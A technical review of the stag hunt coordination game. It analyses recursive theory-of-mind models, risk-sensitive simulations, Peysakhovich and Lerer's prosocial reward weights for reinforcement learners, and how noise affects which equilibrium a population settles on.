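The simulation also doesn't show how much risk hunters can overcome through sophistication. Yoshida and colleagues did not vary the payoffs, and they show them only as a colour map without numbers, so p* can't be calculated. A hunter who waits alone at the stag seems to lose only the hare it could have caught in the meantime, and no payoff on the board corresponds to g = −4.

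### Six people and two computer partners

In the experiment, six adults each hunted with a computer partner in a two-dimensional maze. Two hares stayed put, and a hunter who moved onto a hare's square caught it for 10 points. The stag ran away and could always escape a lone hunter, but two hunters could trap it between them for 20 points each. The stag moved first, then the person, then the computer partner. Both hunters started each round with 15 points and lost one with every move. A round ended at the first catch, or after a limit that varied between 10 and 20 moves so that people could not plan around it. Four of the 240 rounds reached the limit.

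Each person played forty rounds in four blocks of ten, alternating between two computer partners from block to block. Partner A went for a hare unless both hunters were already close to the stag, and partner B chased the stag even when a hare was near. Yoshida and colleagues fitted their model to the partners' moves and estimated that A was order 1 and B was order 5.

The researchers then compared sixteen models of the human moves. In eight, people played at one fixed order, from 1 to 8, and in the rest they inferred the partner's order under a bound from 1 to 8. The models with inference fitted better, and the best of them had a bound of 5. The paper shows one person's record as typical, and in it the player settled one order above each partner.

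The result is good evidence that people changed their play to suit the partner, but weaker evidence that they did so by recursive reasoning. The partners alternated between chasing stags and chasing hares, so any model that adapts has an advantage over one that can't, and the only adaptive models in the comparison were the recursive ones. A model that learned "this partner tends to go for hares" would also have beaten a fixed-order model, but Yoshida and colleagues did not include one that learned this way. They instead cite a brain-imaging study by other researchers, in which fictitious play, the non-recursive belief rule from the previous section, explained people's choices better than reward learning alone.

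The bound of 5 may not be the limit of people's ability. Neither partner played above order 5, so nobody had a reason to go beyond order 6, and a person capable of more would have played the same way. Yoshida, Dolan and Friston note that other studies usually find between one and a half and three steps of strategic thinking. They suggest one reason is that those studies mostly used one-shot games, which reward planning less, and add that the levels in their own model count something different.

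### How risky was the hunt?

In the model of the experiment, a stag is worth 1, a hare 1/2 and an empty-handed round 0. Reduced to a single choice between stag and hare, this gives h = 1, c = m = 1/2 and g = 0, so

p* = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2) = 1/2.

People earned 20 points for stag, 10 for hare and 0 for catching nothing, so hare is not risk-dominant by this measure either.

Two rules of the actual game move the threshold a little. First, players lost a point for each move. If trapping the stag takes three moves longer than reaching a hare, the gain from stag shrinks from 10 points to 7, and p* rises to 10/17, or 0.59. Second, the round ended at the first catch, so when both hunters went for hares, only one could catch one. If each succeeds half the time, they average 5 points rather than 10, and this rule alone lowers p* to 1/3. With both adjustments, p* is 5/12, or 0.42. People could also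 watch their partner and give up on the stag partway, having lost a few points.

This stag hunt was milder than the g = −4 game, and one of the two partners was practically certain to cooperate. The paper reports the orders of sophistication that people used but not how many rounds ended with a stag, so we can't tell from it how often sophistication helped, even under these easier conditions.

Its general payoff table also seems to contain an error. In the PubMed Central copy, the ordering under the table is A > B ≥ C > D, where C is the payoff for hunting stag alone and D is the payoff when both hunt hare. In the notation used here, that is h > c ≥ g > m. Stag would then be the better choice whatever the partner did, so the second equilibrium the paper describes would not exist. The intended order is presumably A > B ≥ D > C, which matches the definition Peysakhovich and Lerer give. This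 ordering doesn't affect the simulations or the experiment, because they use payoffs for positions on a board.

### Sophisticated players and prosocial ones

Near the end of the paper, Yoshida and colleagues ask whether sophistication is needed at all. They argue that two simple players could behave exactly like two very sophisticated ones if they had the right rewards.

The argument is a rearrangement of the value equation. At equilibrium, the value of a state to a sophisticated player is its payoff ℓ plus the value expected after the next move, given a partner who has goals. An order-1 player computes the second part for a partner without goals, and gets it wrong. To make up for the error, one can replace the payoff with a new one:

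ℓ* = ℓ + (value expected with a sophisticated partner) − (value expected with a purposeless partner).

With ℓ* as its reward, the order-1 player arrives at the same values as the sophisticated player and so makes the same moves.

In the two-step hunt at g = −4, for example, a first hunter who expects a random reply values stag at −1, although its true value is 2. The correction for stag is therefore 2 − (−1) = 3. Hare yields 1 whatever the partner does, so its correction is 0. A naive hunter who receives a bonus of 3 for choosing stag compares 2 for stag with 1 for hare and picks stag, while still believing that the partner acts at random.

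Yoshida and colleagues call the added term prosocial. It makes states that reward the partner attractive to the player too, and it lowers the value of a hare when the partner is far from any payoff. They compare this reduction to guilt. They suggest that natural selection could shape rewards in this way, since birds are more likely to find nursing their young rewarding than to reason about what the chicks believe.

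But the correction contains only the player's own expected value, not the partner's payoff, and the resemblance to altruism comes from the structure of the game. Computing the bonus of 3 also required knowing how a sophisticated partner would reply, so someone had to solve the game before setting the simple player's reward. This makes the method circular for training agents unless something else, such as evolution, finds the rewards first.

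The paper notes that the equivalence holds only at equilibrium, because a sophisticated player adjusts to the partner on the way there, while a prosocial player in this model keeps to one strategy throughout. It adds that the equivalence may not hold in other games. In some competitive games between firms, for example, understanding a rival's profits leads to very different behaviour from caring about them.

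The first limit also applies to how Yoshida and colleagues rule out prosocial motives in their six subjects. The subjects changed strategy depending on the partner, so a fixed strategy, and with it a fixed prosocial reward, could not explain their play. This rules out only prosocial players who don't learn, because someone who cares about the partner's points and also learns from experience would change strategy too.

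### How Peysakhovich and Lerer cite the paper

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) cite Yoshida and colleagues for the claim that the basin of attraction of the stag equilibrium changes if both agents optimise the joint reward. They also list the 2008 paper among proposals for modifying independent reinforcement learners.

The 2008 paper makes neither point in those terms. It doesn't discuss basins of attraction, and none of its players learns a policy from rewards. It does describe the recursion as a way of optimising the group's behaviour, and its summary mentions prosocial altruism that comes from optimising a "joint-utility function", which is probably why it is cited. But the rewards in question are the corrected payoffs ℓ*, and the paper doesn't show that adding the two players' rewards would have the same effect.

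The 2008 paper compares orders of reasoning, and its "starting points" are places on the board rather than initial policies. It therefore comes close to supporting the claim about joint reward and basins only on a generous reading. High-order hunters end at the stag from starting positions across the whole board, and the equivalence implies that simple hunters with corrected payoffs would settle there too. The next section covers Peysakhovich and Lerer's own theorem, which does support the claim.

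### Adding human attitudes to risk

Ferreira, Santos and Pequito (2021), in *Risk sensitivity and theory of mind in human coordination*, simulated the same hunt with players that have human-like biases about risk. Despite the title, the study had no human subjects. The players use cumulative prospect theory, a model of how people judge uncertain outcomes. They treat outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, can give losses extra weight, and distort probabilities.

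The authors start with a one-shot game in which h = 5, g = −1 and c = m = 1. For unbiased players, p* is 1/3, so stag is already risk-dominant. They then solve for the probability of stag at which biased hunters are indifferent between the two actions, and treat it as the rate at which these hunters choose stag. On this reading, biases that raise this probability above 1/3, which can include loss aversion, improve coordination.

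The opposite conclusion holds for anyone who learns or responds to beliefs, because the indifference point is the belief threshold. A probability distortion close to the standard human one lowers the threshold in this game only slightly, from 0.33 to about 0.31. If losses also count double, the threshold rises to about 0.42, so loss aversion makes these hunters more reluctant to hunt stag.

The spatial version copies the 2008 board, with 16 positions and the animals in the same places. Players can move left, stay or move right, but these actions sometimes fail, and players discount future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. Biased players moved towards the stag as their order rose. Coordination reached its best level once one hunter was at order 2 and the other at order 1, and orders above 3 changed nothing in the long run. With a reference point of 1, greater sophistication shifted the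 pair from hunting hares to mostly hunting stags. Unbiased players failed to coordinate under the same conditions, although a pair with one biased hunter did better than a pair with none.

Much of this advantage comes from the distortion Ferreira and colleagues chose for the spatial hunt, which inflates probabilities far more than the standard human one. It treats a one-in-three chance as 58%. It also inflates the chance of ending up alone, but with 5 to gain and 1 to lose, the net effect favours stag. Applied to the one-shot game, this distortion lowers the threshold from 0.33 to about 0.13. These hunters will go after a stag even when their partner is very likely to stay away, so their coordination is unsurprising.

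The players in the 2008 simulation had no biases and still reached the stag. That seems to contradict Ferreira and colleagues, who write that theory of mind steers hunters to the best outcome and that the classical setup could not do this without an additional mechanism. Their own results suggest that this mechanism can be patience. When they raised the discount factor to 0.95, biased and unbiased players both coordinated on stag, and at 0.85 both preferred hare. The hare is at least eight moves from the stag, so a hunter at the hare counts a reward at the stag at no more than 66% of its size with the higher factor and 27% with the lower. The 2008 players don't discount at all, so they are even more patient than the players with the higher factor.

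The results are also sensitive to small changes in how players value rewards. Ferreira and colleagues report that raising rewards to the power 0.99, a very slight curve, was enough to make coordination hard to reach even for sophisticated players. Real people's tastes vary much more than that, so the results provide little evidence about whether people coordinate for this reason.

### Later studies with the same hunt

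Yoshida's group later used the task to study the brain. People again played with a computer, but this time they didn't know their partner was one, and its sophistication changed from time to time, as the review *Computational and dynamic models in neuroimaging* describes. In *Neural Mechanisms of Belief Inference during Cooperative Games*, Yoshida, Seymour and colleagues found that activity in one part of the prefrontal cortex tracked people's uncertainty about the partner's strategy, while activity in another part tracked the depth of their own recursion.

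In a second study, *Cooperation and heterogeneity of the autistic mind*, Yoshida, Dziobek and colleagues (2010) gave the task to autistic adults. Those with more severe symptoms had more difficulty inferring their partner's sophistication, while the ability to plan several steps ahead was instead associated with general intellectual level. Kishida, Li and colleagues (2012), in *New approaches to investigating social gestures in autism spectrum disorder*, considered this especially promising because the model separates two abilities that ordinary scores combine. The link with symptoms supports the model better than the original fit to six people does, because symptom scores come from outside the game. It still doesn't establish that recursion leads people to choose stag.

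Another group reported a related pattern in *Investigation of autistic traits through strategic decision-making in games with adaptive agents*. People with more autistic traits cooperated less with a computer partner that simulated theory of mind. They cooperated more than others with a partner that picked its prey at random at the start of the game and stuck to it. A player can catch stags with that second partner by watching where it is going, without modeling its reasoning.

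More recent work has not settled whether cooperation requires theory of mind. In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025) built an agent that infers whether others are like itself and cooperates if they are. Cooperation emerged when such agents evolved in simulation. The review *Utilizing social foraging as a framework to study decisions in groups* credits the spatial stag hunt with showing that recursive reasoning drives cooperation. But it also describes hunters trained by deep reinforcement learning that developed complementary roles without theory of mind. These hunters shared their rewards and responded to their distance from one another.

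## What did Peysakhovich and Lerer show in 2018?

Yoshida and colleagues' corrected payoffs would lead simple players to hunt stag, but someone has to solve the game before setting those payoffs. Peysakhovich and Lerer tried a change of reward that avoids this step, letting a learner count part of its partner's reward as its own. They considered a designer who controls only one of two learners, while the other learns from its own reward. They asked whether the designer could change the first learner's reward so that both end up hunting stag.

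In two-player matrix games the change makes stag more likely, and a theorem explains why. The results for larger groups and longer games are mixed. Peysakhovich and Lerer's 2018 publication is a two-page conference abstract that describes four Markov games and shows one figure of sample results. The theorem, the matrix games, the groups of five and the account of what went wrong are in the full paper from 2017.

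### Counting the partner's reward

For an agent i with partner j, the new utility is

Uᵢ = (1 − α)Rᵢ + αRⱼ,

where Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the two rewards and α is the prosocial weight. At α = 0 the agent is selfish, and at α = 1 it cares only about its partner's reward. At α = 0.5 it counts both equally, which Peysakhovich and Lerer call fully prosocial. Their experiments use only 0 and 0.5. With a weight close to 1, an agent may give up more than its partner gains, whereas an agent with a weight of at most 0.5 gives up reward only if the pair's total goes up.

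In a stag hunt, the agent's own utilities become:

| | Partner chooses stag | Partner chooses hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | h | (1 − α)g + αc |
| **Hare** | (1 − α)c + αg | m |

The utilities at the two equilibria stay the same, because both players get equal rewards there. Only the mismatches change. Choosing hare when the partner chooses stag now costs the agent h − c + α(c − g), and choosing stag when the partner chooses hare costs it m − g − α(c − g). The first loss has grown by as much as the second has shrunk, so their sum is still h − c + m − g. The belief threshold is the second loss divided by this sum:

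p*(α) = [(m − g) − α(c − g)] / (h − c + m − g).

Since c is larger than g, the threshold falls steadily as α rises. It reaches zero at

α = (m − g) / (c − g).

At this weight, stag is weakly dominant for the agent. It is better than hare if there is any chance the partner hunts stag, and equally good otherwise.

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that the stag equilibrium's basin of attraction grows with either player's prosocial weight. They also prove that at some weight, no greater than 1, learning from any mixed starting point leads to stag, even if only one player has that weight. They first show that changing the utility creates no new equilibria. Joint stag hunting is still an equilibrium because it gives both players their highest reward. A mismatch, where one player hunts stag and the other hunts hare, can't be an equilibrium because the hare hunter gains by switching to stag. The rest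 follows from the threshold. An agent with a threshold of zero keeps hunting stag, so its partner learns from its own reward that hunting stag gives a higher reward than hunting hare.

How prosocial the agent has to be depends on c. In all the two-player matrix experiments, c equals m, so the required weight is 1 and the agent would have to ignore its own reward. Even then, it prefers stag only if its partner sometimes hunts stag. If the partner always hunts hare, the agent is indifferent between stag and hare, because its choice doesn't change the partner's reward.

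If c is larger than m, a smaller weight is enough. The minimum is 2/3 in van Damme's stag hunt (h = 4, g = 0, c = 3, m = 2) and 1/3 in Skyrms's repeated prisoner's dilemma (h = 5, g = 1.5, c = 4.5, m = 2.5). A weight of 0.5 makes stag weakly dominant whenever a mismatched pair earns at least as much in total as two hare hunters (c + g ≥ 2m).

A weight of 0.5 does always bring the agent's threshold below 1/2. Setting α = 0.5 gives

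p*(0.5) = [m − (c + g)/2] / (h − c + m − g),

which is below 1/2 whenever m < h, and so in every stag hunt. The reason is simple. An agent that counts both rewards equally doesn't care which of the two players is left hunting stag alone. Against a partner that picks at random, the mismatches therefore cancel out, and the agent compares h with m. It prefers stag however low g is.

Footnote 5 of the full paper swaps the risk-dominance labels, which would reverse this result. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (Wang, Beliaev and colleagues, 2021) states the condition correctly for the same family of games.

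Peysakhovich and Lerer extend the theorem to two-player games with more than two strategies, as long as every pair of strategies forms a stag hunt. If the players have settled on an equilibrium other than the best one, a sufficiently prosocial agent prefers to switch to the strategy of a better equilibrium, because this raises its partner's reward from m to c. The partner's best reply is always to match, so the pair moves to better equilibria until it reaches the best one. In their proof, they state that some weight below 1 is always enough, but this is false if c equals m, as in the running example.

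### How much does the basin grow?

In the running example (h = 2, c = m = 1), the formula reduces to p*(α) = (1 − α)p*, so a weight of 0.5 halves the threshold. At g = −1, the threshold falls from 2/3 to 1/3.

The two belief learners in the earlier example started at g = −1 with beliefs of 0.9 and 0.5, and ended at hare because agent 1 gave up after hunting stag alone for four rounds. If agent 1 is fully prosocial, it keeps hunting stag until its belief falls to 1/3. Agent 2's belief passes 2/3 after six rounds, when agent 1's is still 0.56, and from then on both hunt stag. Agent 1 hunts stag alone for two more rounds than before, so it loses 4 points compared with hunting hare, but it recovers them in the next four rounds. If agent 2 is the prosocial one instead, its initial belief of 0.5 is already above its threshold, so both hunt stag immediately.

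For policy gradient, write p₁ and p₂ for the two agents' own thresholds. Agent 1's gradient is

(h − c + m − g)(θ2 − p₁),

and agent 2's is the same with θ1 and p₂. The factor in front doesn't contain α, so the argument for selfish agents carries over, and the pair reaches stag if

θ1 + θ2 > p₁ + p₂.

At g = −1 the thresholds add up to 4/3 for two selfish agents, 1 if one agent is fully prosocial, and 2/3 if both are. If the starting probabilities are uniformly random, the chance of reaching stag is 22%, 50% and 78% respectively. (These figures and those in the table are this report's own calculations, for agents that follow exact gradients on their probabilities.)

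| g | p* | No prosocial agent | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 50% | 72% | 88% |
| −1 | 2/3 | 22% | 50% | 78% |
| −4 | 5/6 | 6% | 28% | 65% |
| −100 | 0.99 | 0.02% | 13% | 51% |

Prosociality matters most when g, the payoff for hunting stag alone, is very low. As g falls without limit, the chance that both agents learn to hunt stag goes to zero if both are selfish, but remains at least 12.5% if one is prosocial and at least 50% if both are.

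Untrained networks usually start with a probability of playing stag near 1/2. From there, the pair reaches stag only if the two thresholds, θ1 and θ2, add up to less than about 1. With one prosocial agent, the sum is below 1 when p* is below 2/3, which requires g to be above −1. With two, it is always below 1. The same sum determines which equilibrium is risk-dominant under Harsanyi and Selten's product of losses, applied to the agents' new utilities. So a single prosocial agent doesn't always make stag risk-dominant for the pair, even though its own threshold is always below 1/2.

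Even a designer who cares only about their own agent's reward should want it to be prosocial here. At g = −1, the agent's average reward after training is 1 plus the probability of reaching the stag equilibrium. Making the agent prosocial raises this average from 1.22 to 1.5 if its partner is selfish, and from 1.5 to 1.78 if its partner is prosocial. Two designers with separate agents would therefore both choose prosociality. Neither could do better by leaving it to the other, because the two players earn the same as each other at either equilibrium.

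### The two-player experiment

Peysakhovich and Lerer tested the prediction on the running example with different values of g. Their agents started from random settings, learned by policy gradient, and converted stored scores to probabilities. Each pair trained for 400 rounds with Adam, a standard optimiser, at a learning rate of 0.01. The outcome was the agents' average behaviour over the last 50 rounds, averaged across 300 replicates.

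Selfish pairs often failed to coordinate, and both g and the prosocial weight affected how often pairs reached stag. One prosocial agent helped almost as much as two, though it didn't guarantee stag. The formula predicts this lack of a guarantee when c equals m. It is harder to explain why one agent did almost as well as two, since the calculation above gives 50% for one and 78% for two at g = −1. The starting points may be the reason. From starts near 1/2, one prosocial agent is as good as two for any g above −1, and a gap should appear only below that.

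Wang and colleagues trained pairs of selfish Q-learners with neural networks on games with the same payoffs, 1,024 times per game. The pairs reached stag in 25.4% of runs at g = −2, where p* is 0.75, in 8.6% at g = −6, where it is 0.875, and in none at g = −10, where it is 0.92. Exploration started at ε = 0.3 and fell over time. A pair can keep hunting stag only if ε is below 2(1 − p*), which is 0.5 at g = −2, 0.25 at g = −6 and 0.17 at g = −10. In the last two games, ε started above this limit, so early exploration was enough to make a pair that had found stag stop hunting it.

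Another of Wang and colleagues' games also tests prosociality, although they don't present it that way. Two players get 2 each at the better equilibrium, 1 each at the worse one and 0 each if they mismatch. Two fully prosocial agents playing the running example at g = −1 have the same utilities, because the mismatch rewards of −1 and 1 average to 0. The Q-learners reached the better equilibrium in 56.8% of runs. This is more than twice the rate of the selfish pairs at g = −2, though part of the difference must come from the milder g. It is also well below the 78% from the gradient calculation, which is therefore probably a poor guide to how often Q-learners succeed.

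### Groups of five

Peysakhovich and Lerer then put five agents on a network. In each round, an agent picked one action, played it against every agent it was connected to, and received the average (or total) of the payoffs. They used a star network, in which four outer agents were each connected only to a central one, and a fully connected network, in which every agent played every other. The learning method and run lengths were the same as for pairs.

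On the star network, making only the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that the whole group ended up hunting stag. On the fully connected network, a single prosocial agent had little influence, and even several might not help.

In the star, an outer agent's reward depends only on what the centre does, and the centre's depends on the average outer agent. So with exact gradients and averaged payoffs, the centre and the average outer agent follow the same equations as two players, at least until some agent's probability reaches 0 or 1. At g = −1, a prosocial centre lowers the sum of the thresholds from 1.33 to 1, just as one prosocial agent does in a pair. One prosocial outer agent would lower the sum much less, because it makes up only a quarter of the average. Its own threshold also falls less, because its action affects only a quarter of the centre's reward.

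A member of the full network has four partners, and one reliable stag hunter among them isn't enough. At g = −1, if one partner always hunts stag and the other three do so half the time, the average rate of stag hunting among the partners is 62.5%, below the selfish threshold of 66.7%.

The prosocial agent's motive may also be weaker on this network, because each of its partners gets only a quarter of its reward from the game with that agent. The paper doesn't specify how an agent on a network weighs several partners. If it gives half the weight to its own reward and half to the average reward of the other four, its action's effect on the others counts only a quarter as much as the effect on itself. The agent then behaves as if α were 0.2 in each two-player game. Its threshold at g = −1 falls only to 0.53, so from a start near 1/2 it drifts to hare as well. The same would happen if all five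 agents were prosocial, which would explain why adding more of them might not help.

For comparison, Wang and colleagues found that fully connected groups of selfish Q-learners at g = −6 reached stag in 8.6% of runs with two agents, 7.8% with three and 5.1% with four.

The results were worst in the weak-link game, a group version of the stag hunt that economists have long studied with human players. Each of five players chooses an effort from 0 to 5. The lowest effort in the group determines the success of the project, and player i earns

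A × (lowest effort) − (own effort).

If A is above 1, any effort level shared by all five players is an equilibrium, and the best one is for everyone to choose 5. In a choice between full effort and none, h is 5A − 5, g is −5, and c and m are 0, so p* is 1/A. Here p* is the required probability that all four other players make the effort, which is 1/2 at A = 2. If they decide independently, each has to make the effort with a probability of at least 84%.

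Peysakhovich and Lerer ran 100 replicates with different values of A. Even when A was high and all five agents were prosocial, the groups coordinated poorly on the best equilibrium. The paper gives no specific reason, but the payoffs suggest one. Suppose the other four agents start by choosing among the six effort levels at random. Raising one's effort by a step subtracts 1 from one's reward and adds A only if all four others are already at the new level or above. In the experiments, a prosocial agent gave half its weight to the group's average reward. If that average includes the agent itself, the step subtracts 0.6 from its weighted reward instead of 1.

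| Raising effort to | Chance that all four others are at least there | Worth it to a selfish agent if A is above | Worth it to a prosocial agent if A is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 20% | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 6% | 16 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 1.2% | 81 | 49 |
| 5 | 0.08% | 1,296 | 778 |

At A = 10, a selfish agent does best with an effort of 2 at the start of training, and a prosocial one with an effort of 3. Prosociality makes an agent give less weight to the cost of its effort, but it doesn't change the chance that somebody else will be the weakest link. Using the sum of everyone's rewards instead of the average would reduce that weight further. Peysakhovich and Lerer note that in a large group, an agent with this reward would ignore its own payoff.

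### Four Markov games

The remaining experiments are the ones in the 2018 abstract. In three of the games, two agents move around a 5 × 5 grid.

In Markov Stag Hunt, the grid contains a stag and two plants. An agent that steps on a plant gets 1 point. If both agents step on the stag at the same time, they get 5 points each, but an agent that steps on it alone loses points. The stag moves towards the nearest agent, though an agent that keeps moving away can always escape. If we treat a meeting with the stag as a single choice between the stag and one plant, then h = 5 and c = m = 1, and p* reaches 1/2 when the penalty for stepping on the stag alone is 3.

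In Harvest, plants appear at random, start out young and later mature, living for 20 steps on average. Picking a young plant gives 1 point to the agent that takes it, while picking a mature one gives each agent 2 points. Each agent has to decide whether to pick a young plant or wait and risk the other agent taking it early.

Escalation starts with one marked square. If both agents step on it together, each gets 1 point and a neighbouring square lights up. The game continues in this way until one agent leaves the path. The other agent then loses points in proportion to the length of the streak. If agents look only one step ahead and the penalty is 1 point for each completed step, continuing after T steps has h = 1, g = −T and c = m = 0, so p* is T/(T + 1). This is 1/2 after one step and 0.9 after nine. An agent that also values later steps would have a lower threshold, but the growing penalty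 still makes each step riskier than the one before.

Escalation Pong applies the same idea to an Atari game. Both players get a point each time either hits the ball, and when a player misses, the *other* player receives a penalty that grows with the number of hits.

In all four games, the agents were convolutional neural networks that received the screen or board as pixels and learned by policy gradient. Training lasted 200,000 episodes for Markov Stag Hunt and Harvest, 500,000 episodes for Escalation and 380,000 games for Escalation Pong. Peysakhovich and Lerer compared the payoffs "our agent" received when neither agent was prosocial, when only "our agent" was, and when both were.

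As in the matrix game, higher risk led to less coordination and prosocial weights led to more. In the two Escalation games, payoffs changed smoothly with the level of risk and the number of prosocial agents, because there are many joint policies between giving up at once and going on forever, and a pair can learn to continue one step at a time. Markov Stag Hunt and Harvest don't allow this gradual learning, and pairs ended up either always cooperating or never cooperating. An intermediate average payoff in these games therefore means that some pairs succeeded and others failed. Prosociality had the weakest effect in Markov Stag Hunt and in the riskiest version of Harvest.

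A single prosocial agent helped in Harvest but did little in Markov Stag Hunt. Peysakhovich and Lerer attribute this to what untrained agents encounter. In Harvest, an agent that moves at random will often pick mature plants by accident, especially if plants spend much of their lives mature. If one agent learns to wait, the other easily learns to do the same. In Markov Stag Hunt, the stag follows the nearest agent, so both agents step on it together only if the one it isn't chasing wanders onto it at the right moment. Far more often, the chased agent meets the stag alone and loses points. Even a prosocial agent learns from this to avoid the stag. If both agents are prosocial, each also has a reason to spare the other the penalty by joining it at the stag, and coordination improves.

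The threshold formula points to a second reason. If each plant in Harvest is a separate game and waiting always succeeds, two agents that wait get 2 each, an agent that rushes gets 1 if the other waits, and two that rush each get the plant half the time. So h = 2, c = 1, m = 1/2 and g = 0, and p* is 1/3. Waiting becomes weakly dominant at a weight of exactly 0.5, the weight used in the experiments. In Markov Stag Hunt, an agent that collects plants gains nothing from its partner's failed hunt, so c is about equal to m, and a weight of 0.5 can't make hunting dominant. This comparison leaves out how long an agent has to wait in Harvest, and that delay is presumably why prosociality helped less in the riskiest version.

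Harvest also shows that payoffs at the equilibria aren't enough to predict the outcome. Changing the share of its life that a plant stays young doesn't affect what agents earn if both always wait or both always rush. But it changes what a randomly moving agent earns, and so which behaviour training reinforces first. Peysakhovich and Lerer saw an extreme case when they made the stag run away from the agents. Agents exploring at random hardly ever reached it at the same time, and they never learned to hunt it. A prosocial weight can't help here, because it only changes how agents value a joint catch, which they have yet to experience.

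### What prosociality costs

The argument for a prosocial agent depends on the game being a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, a selfish partner can exploit the agent. In Skyrms's one-shot version, players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0. A fully prosocial agent values a mismatch at 1.5, so it prefers to cooperate whatever its partner does. A selfish partner learns to defect, leaving the agent with 0 when it could have got 1 by defecting. The agent's cooperation raises the total from 2 to 3, as a weight of 0.5 guarantees, but all of the gain goes to the partner. For games like this, Peysakhovich and Lerer recommend strategies that cooperate only if the partner does. A designer who doesn't know what kind of game the agent will face can't be sure that prosociality is in the agent's interest.

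The partner also has to be able to learn. Suppose that at g = −1 the partner hunts stag in 40% of rounds and never changes. A fully prosocial agent has a threshold of 1/3, so it hunts stag and earns 0.2 per round on average, while a selfish agent would hunt hare and earn 1. An agent that hunts stag alone can recover its losses later if its partner adapts, but it never will with this partner.

If an agent's actions have little effect on what others earn, adding their rewards to its own mostly adds noise. Peysakhovich and Lerer also warn that this noise can slow convergence, and that agents have little such effect in most environments. In the fully connected network, for example, three quarters of each partner's reward comes from games the prosocial agent doesn't play.

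Wang and colleagues also object that the method assumes someone can force agents to be prosocial, and they look for a way to help agents that remain selfish. Their objection is fair when both agents are made prosocial, but a designer who changes only their own agent doesn't have to force anyone. That designer does need to know the partner's reward at every step, which an ordinary independent learner never observes. Tang and colleagues object that sharing rewards was not enough to find the best strategy in their own longer grid games.

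## Do noise and long training lead to the better equilibrium?

Two agents that always hunt hare never find out what they would earn by hunting stag together. If both sometimes act at random, they will occasionally hunt stag in the same round and earn h each, which can move the pair to stag. Even over a long run, though, a little noise won't move every pair to stag, because random moves also break up pairs that already hunt it. Whether pairs move more easily to stag or away from it depends on p*, and when p* is above 1/2, small persistent noise usually favours hare.

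### Counting mistakes

The standard analysis comes from two 1993 papers, one by Kandori, Mailath and Rob and the other by Young. In both, agents in a population usually choose the best reply to what the others are doing but occasionally make a mistake. These mistakes keep the population moving between all-stag and all-hare. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if the share of time the population spends there does not vanish as the probability of a mistake approaches zero.

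Suppose that at each step one of N agents, picked at random, revises its action. It picks the better action against the current population with probability 1 − ε and makes a mistake, picking the other action, with probability ε. Stag is the better action if the share of stag hunters is above p*. A population that starts at all-hare can reach that share only through mistakes, and it needs N·p* of them, rounded up. Best replies then move it to all-stag. A population that starts at all-stag needs N(1 − p*) mistakes to leave, also rounded up.

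Each additional mistake needed to escape an equilibrium multiplies the chance of escape by roughly ε, so when ε is small, the population leaves the equilibrium that requires fewer mistakes far more often. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*. It implies that if agents care only about expected reward and the population is large enough for rounding not to matter, stag is the only stochastically stable outcome when p* is below 1/2, and hare is the only one when p* is above 1/2.

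With ten agents and p* = 2/3, stag is the better action once seven agents hunt it. Leaving hare therefore takes seven mistakes. Leaving stag takes only four, because six stag hunters are too few. In the long run, the time at all-stag divided by the time at all-hare is exactly

(ε / (1 − ε))³,

where the exponent is the difference between seven and four. At ε = 0.1, all-hare is 729 times as common as all-stag, and at ε = 0.01 it is about 970,000 times as common. If p* is 1/3 instead, the two counts swap, and noise does lead to stag.

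### Log-linear learning

In the model above, the probability of a mistake doesn't depend on how much payoff the agent loses by making it. Under log-linear learning, mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer. One agent at a time revises its action by the Boltzmann rule at temperature τ. For a two-player stag hunt, the long-run behaviour has an exact solution.

The solution uses a potential, which is a single function Φ of the two actions that changes by exactly as much as the reward of whichever player switches. In a stag hunt, one such function is

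- Φ = h − c if both hunt stag,
- Φ = m − g if both hunt hare,
- Φ = 0 if their actions differ.

For example, a hare hunter who joins a stag hunter gains h − c, and the potential rises from 0 to h − c. A lone stag hunter who switches to hare gains m − g, and the potential rises from 0 to m − g.

Under log-linear learning, the share of time at each pair of actions is proportional to e^(Φ/τ). Therefore

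share at stag = e^((h − c)/τ) / Z

share at hare = e^((m − g)/τ) / Z

Z = e^((h − c)/τ) + e^((m − g)/τ) + 2,

where the 2 covers the two mismatches. As τ falls to zero, the larger exponent takes over completely. The pair ends up at hare if m − g is larger than h − c, which is the condition p* > 1/2 again.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* works this out for a game with h = 4, c = m = 3 and g = 1, where p* is 2/3. The running example at g = −1 has the same long-run shares because h − c is 1 and m − g is 2 in both games.

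| Temperature τ | Both hunt stag | Both hunt hare | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.9% | 42.7% | 31.4% |
| 0.5 | 11.5% | 85.3% | 3.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.005% | 99.995% | almost never |

At the lowest temperature, the agents spend 99.995% of their time at the equilibrium that pays 3 rather than at stag, which pays 4. Reducing the noise removes the mismatches, but it also nearly eliminates the time they spend at stag.

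The monograph concludes that more samples, a larger network or a better learning rate will not help independent learners that keep exploring. This is right for log-linear learning when p* is above 1/2, but the calculation does not establish it for independent learners in general. A log-linear agent knows what each action would earn against its partner's current action, whereas an independent learner has to estimate this from its own rewards. The result also describes an average over an unlimited run, so it may not describe a training run of finite length.

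### How long the switch takes

The waiting times for ten agents at p* = 2/3 are very uneven. The table gives the average number of revisions before enough agents have made mistakes for the other action to become better.

| Mistake rate ε | From all-stag | From all-hare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 340 | 200,000 |
| 0.01 | 1.3 million | 1.2 trillion |

When one revision in ten is a mistake, stag hunting breaks down after about 34 revisions per agent. It lasts for about 130,000 revisions per agent when one revision in a hundred is a mistake. At both rates, a population that starts at hare stays there far longer than a population that starts at stag stays at stag.

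Larger populations take longer still. A hundred agents at the same p* need 34 mistakes to leave stag, and even at ε = 0.1 this takes about 76 billion revisions on average. For comparison, Peysakhovich and Lerer trained their pairs on matrix games for 400 rounds. In a large population with rare mistakes, the starting point therefore determines the outcome of any realistic run, and stochastic stability is little help in predicting it.

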